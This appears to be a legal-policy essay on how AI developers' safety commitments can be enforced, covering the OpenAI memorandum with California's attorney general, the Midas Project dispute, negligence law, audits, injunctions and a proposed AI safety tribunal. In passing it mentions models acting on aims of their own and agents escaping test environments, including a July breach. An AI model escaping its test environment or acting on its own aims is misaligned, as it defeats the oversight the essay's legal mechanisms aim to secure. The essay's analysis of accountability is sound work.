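Bonta had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year before he sued it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have complicated or perhaps stopped its plan to become a for-profit business, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) explains. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports.

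That October, OpenAI and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding, and he let the restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

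The memorandum was a negotiated condition in which OpenAI accepted limits on how it governs itself in return for a public authority's consent. Bonta had a strong position because OpenAI was short of time. In spring 2025, TechRider's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, a Romanian report relaying Reuters, noted that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round. In the compliance model, his consent was a very large *R*. He lost most of his leverage once he gave it, because reversing the restructuring would now be about as disruptive as ending FINRA's recognition.

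The method also works only on a company that needs permission for something. Google and Anthropic did not begin as charities, so Bonta had no similar consent to withhold from them. The terms concern who makes decisions at OpenAI and do not specify how safe its models must be. The two sides negotiated them without public comment, and members of the public cannot enforce them.

### When only the attorney general can enforce

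In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not applied them. If so, OpenAI would also have violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that combined High cyber capability with an ability to work alone for long periods, which it did not think this model had. It said it had complied with the law. No court appears to have considered the dispute.

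The Midas Project and Bonta both accused OpenAI of neglecting its framework, but Bonta had more power to investigate and enforce. The Midas Project could compare the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model, but it could not demand test results, and only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Bonta could issue a subpoena and sue when he found the response inadequate.

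An outsider can ask the attorney general to act, but he may refuse. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, asked California to join his lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office replied in 2025 that Musk had not shown how his case served the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, TechRider reports. The risk that competitors could use safety law to delay one another's products is a fair argument for leaving enforcement to a public official. But a breach then goes unpunished if the official is busy, cautious or friendly to the industry.

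Californians could once sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law even if they had lost nothing themselves. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike this way in 1998 over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the state's Supreme Court let his case proceed in 2002. In 2004, voters changed the law so that a private claimant must have lost money or property.

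Four nonprofits are testing that limit in a lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They claim they lost resources by having to divert them from other work to deal with harm from AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits also accuse the companies of violating the state's public policy of promoting safe frontier AI. If a judge agrees, outsiders could use the policy behind SB 53 even though they cannot enforce the Act itself. The companies will probably answer that legislators deliberately gave enforcement to the attorney general.

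### Promise, evidence of care or industry custom

A safety framework is hard to enforce as a contract, because the developer publishes it without asking the public for anything in return. A claimant has a better case arguing that the framework contains false statements. The Federal Trade Commission has treated companies' privacy policies this way since the late 1990s. Most companies could choose what to put in their policies, but the FTC could accuse them of deceiving customers if they didn't follow them.

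A judge can assess a statement about present practice more easily than one about the future. "We monitor every agent" is true or false on the day a company publishes it. A plan is deceptive only if the company never meant to carry it out, or kept repeating it after giving up. Promises are also easier to assess when they include numbers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes an allegation about OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to controlling AI that is smarter than people. Florida alleges that OpenAI provided 1 to 2 per cent. The allegation is untested, but company records could settle it, whereas they could hardly settle whether a company had kept a promise of "appropriate" resources.

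A negligence claim requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer's own safety framework can show that it knew of a danger and thought a precaution feasible. California courts allow a jury to consider an organisation's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care. New York's highest court will not count a breach of an internal rule that demands more than ordinary care, because this would penalise firms for setting themselves a higher standard. The New York approach encourages ambitious frameworks, but it also gives developers reason to argue that their published safeguards went beyond ordinary care and were therefore optional.

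Learned Hand, an influential American judge, expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A person should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm it prevents, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose monitoring every test agent costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, so a developer that omits it is careless. But a developer worried only about a $1 million fine would save money by omitting the monitoring. Liability for negligence makes the developer consider the loss to everyone, provided victims can prove their case and the developer can pay.

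The developer may reply that no one else in the industry takes the precaution either. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that sent other vessels to shelter. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible device. He wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages".

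Pusateri's remark that every major lab has identified the same problem would therefore be a weak defence to a negligence claim, because it shows at most that the problem is difficult. Twelve companies have frameworks that let them judge their own tests, but that does not make the practice reasonable. Industry custom counts more against a developer than for it, because a developer whose rivals all use a safeguard will struggle to argue that the safeguard was impractical.

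Courts disagree about whether an industry association owes a duty of care to the people its guidance affects. In 1996, New Jersey's highest court held an association of blood banks partly liable to a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, because it had failed to recommend a screening test. Three years later, a California court declined to impose such a duty on the same association. If someone sued the Frontier Model Forum over the guidance it publishes for AI developers, a court could rule either way.

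### What an audit proves

Under SB 813, an audit by a state-approved verifier counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. A developer cannot end the case by showing the jury a favourable audit, and a claimant with an unfavourable one still has to prove the rest of her claim.

This rule is sensible because the value of an audit depends on the auditor. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and any auditor passes 95 per cent of the careful ones.

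- A strict auditor passes 10 per cent of the careless ones. Among 200 developers, it passes 95 careful ones and 10 careless ones, so a pass means about a 90 per cent chance that the developer is careful.
- A lenient auditor passes 80 per cent of the careless ones. It passes 95 careful developers and 80 careless ones, so a pass means about a 54 per cent chance, hardly better than the 50 per cent without any audit.

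A conclusive audit would have the same legal effect in both cases. Under SB 813, the claimant can ask who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor was not allowed to see. The Court of Justice reached a comparable result in *Seraing* when it refused to let an unreviewed award count as evidence against people who had taken no part in the arbitration. Jurors may still trust a state-approved verifier more than they should, but judges could reduce this danger by making sure that jurors hear how the developer selected its auditor.

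### Vague promises and late orders

If courts punish companies for breaking their safety commitments, companies will make vaguer ones. SB 53 already creates this incentive. Vague wording can help a company defend itself, as when OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous in its dispute with the Midas Project. Judges could respond by interpreting unclear frameworks against the companies that wrote them, as they often do with contracts.

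Negligence and nuisance claims do not depend on promises, so a developer that deletes a safety commitment still has to take reasonable care. The deleted text could help a claimant show that the developer knew what care required. Similarly, a federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that the FTC could pursue the Wyndham hotel group for unfairly lax data security, as well as for misleading customers about it. But a general duty of care leaves more to argue about than a precise promise, so developers still have some incentive to delete commitments. To remove that incentive altogether, legislators would have to prescribe minimum content for safety frameworks.

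The complaint that courts act too late is harder to answer. Damages are useless after a catastrophe, so a court would have to issue an order beforehand. California judges can do this while a case is pending if the claimant seems likely to win and would suffer more from waiting than the defendant would from the order. Unlike a private claimant, a public authority gets a presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, provided a statute expressly lets it seek such an order and it shows that it will probably win.

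Courts can take a long time to rule even on a request for an urgent order. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. By comparison, OpenAI had gone from its first warning about Astra's cyber capabilities to a limited release in about four weeks.

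The breadth of an order also matters. The four nonprofits want to stop all five companies from developing or deploying models more capable than their current best. A judge would have to define "more capable" and then freeze much of an industry on the basis of forecasts, and might well leave that to legislators. OpenAI made this argument in 2025 against a Hawaii resident who wanted a court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could demonstrate its safety measures. His article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, reports that the company called the regulation of AI a "political question".

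A narrower order would be easier to justify, such as one barring a developer from testing agents with hacking skills until an outside expert had checked the test environment. After the July incident, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition could only ask, but a judge could order a developer to stop. Such an order would help most against recurring failures, such as escapes from test environments, and least against an unforeseen first disaster.

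### A tribunal for AI safety disputes

Ordinary courts are slow, and a company's complaint channel is not independent. Applying the four-part test to these gaps suggests a specialised public tribunal with the powers it would need to rule before a release.

Outsiders would need the right to bring a case, as they have under the Clean Air Act. It lets private citizens sue a polluter if they first give the authorities 60 days' notice and the government does not take up the case itself. A company may release an AI model within four weeks, so the notice period for AI would have to be a few days. The tribunal could require complainants to identify a specific rule and provide some evidence of a breach, and could make those who bring cases in bad faith pay the costs. This would deter rivals from filing bad-faith complaints while still allowing groups such as the Midas Project to bring cases.

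The tribunal would also need unredacted risk reports, test results and logs. If Bonta's account is right, even a state attorney general's subpoena may yield little without a judge to enforce it quickly. British courts handle secret evidence in national security cases with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person barred from seeing the material. Critics object that the advocates can hardly discuss the evidence with the person they represent. This is a serious problem when someone's liberty is at stake, but it matters less when the complainant wants to protect the public and has no personal knowledge to contribute. The developer should see all the evidence against it, except where this would expose an employee who reported a breach.

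An urgent order should be short and reversible. The tribunal could delay a release for 14 days and extend the delay only after hearing both sides. For a developer that earns $21 million a month from a model, two weeks would cost about $10 million, a substantial sum, but small compared with the damage the order might prevent. The tribunal should also be able to order a company to preserve its logs, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

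Either side should be able to appeal from the tribunal to an ordinary court, which would decide questions of law for itself and accept findings of fact that the evidence supports. A public authority should appoint the tribunal's members for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could reward or punish them. Injured people should keep their right to go straight to court, because they never agreed to the tribunal.

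The tribunal's usefulness would still depend on the rules it applied. It could not rule that a developer's threshold was too high until legislators set a minimum standard.
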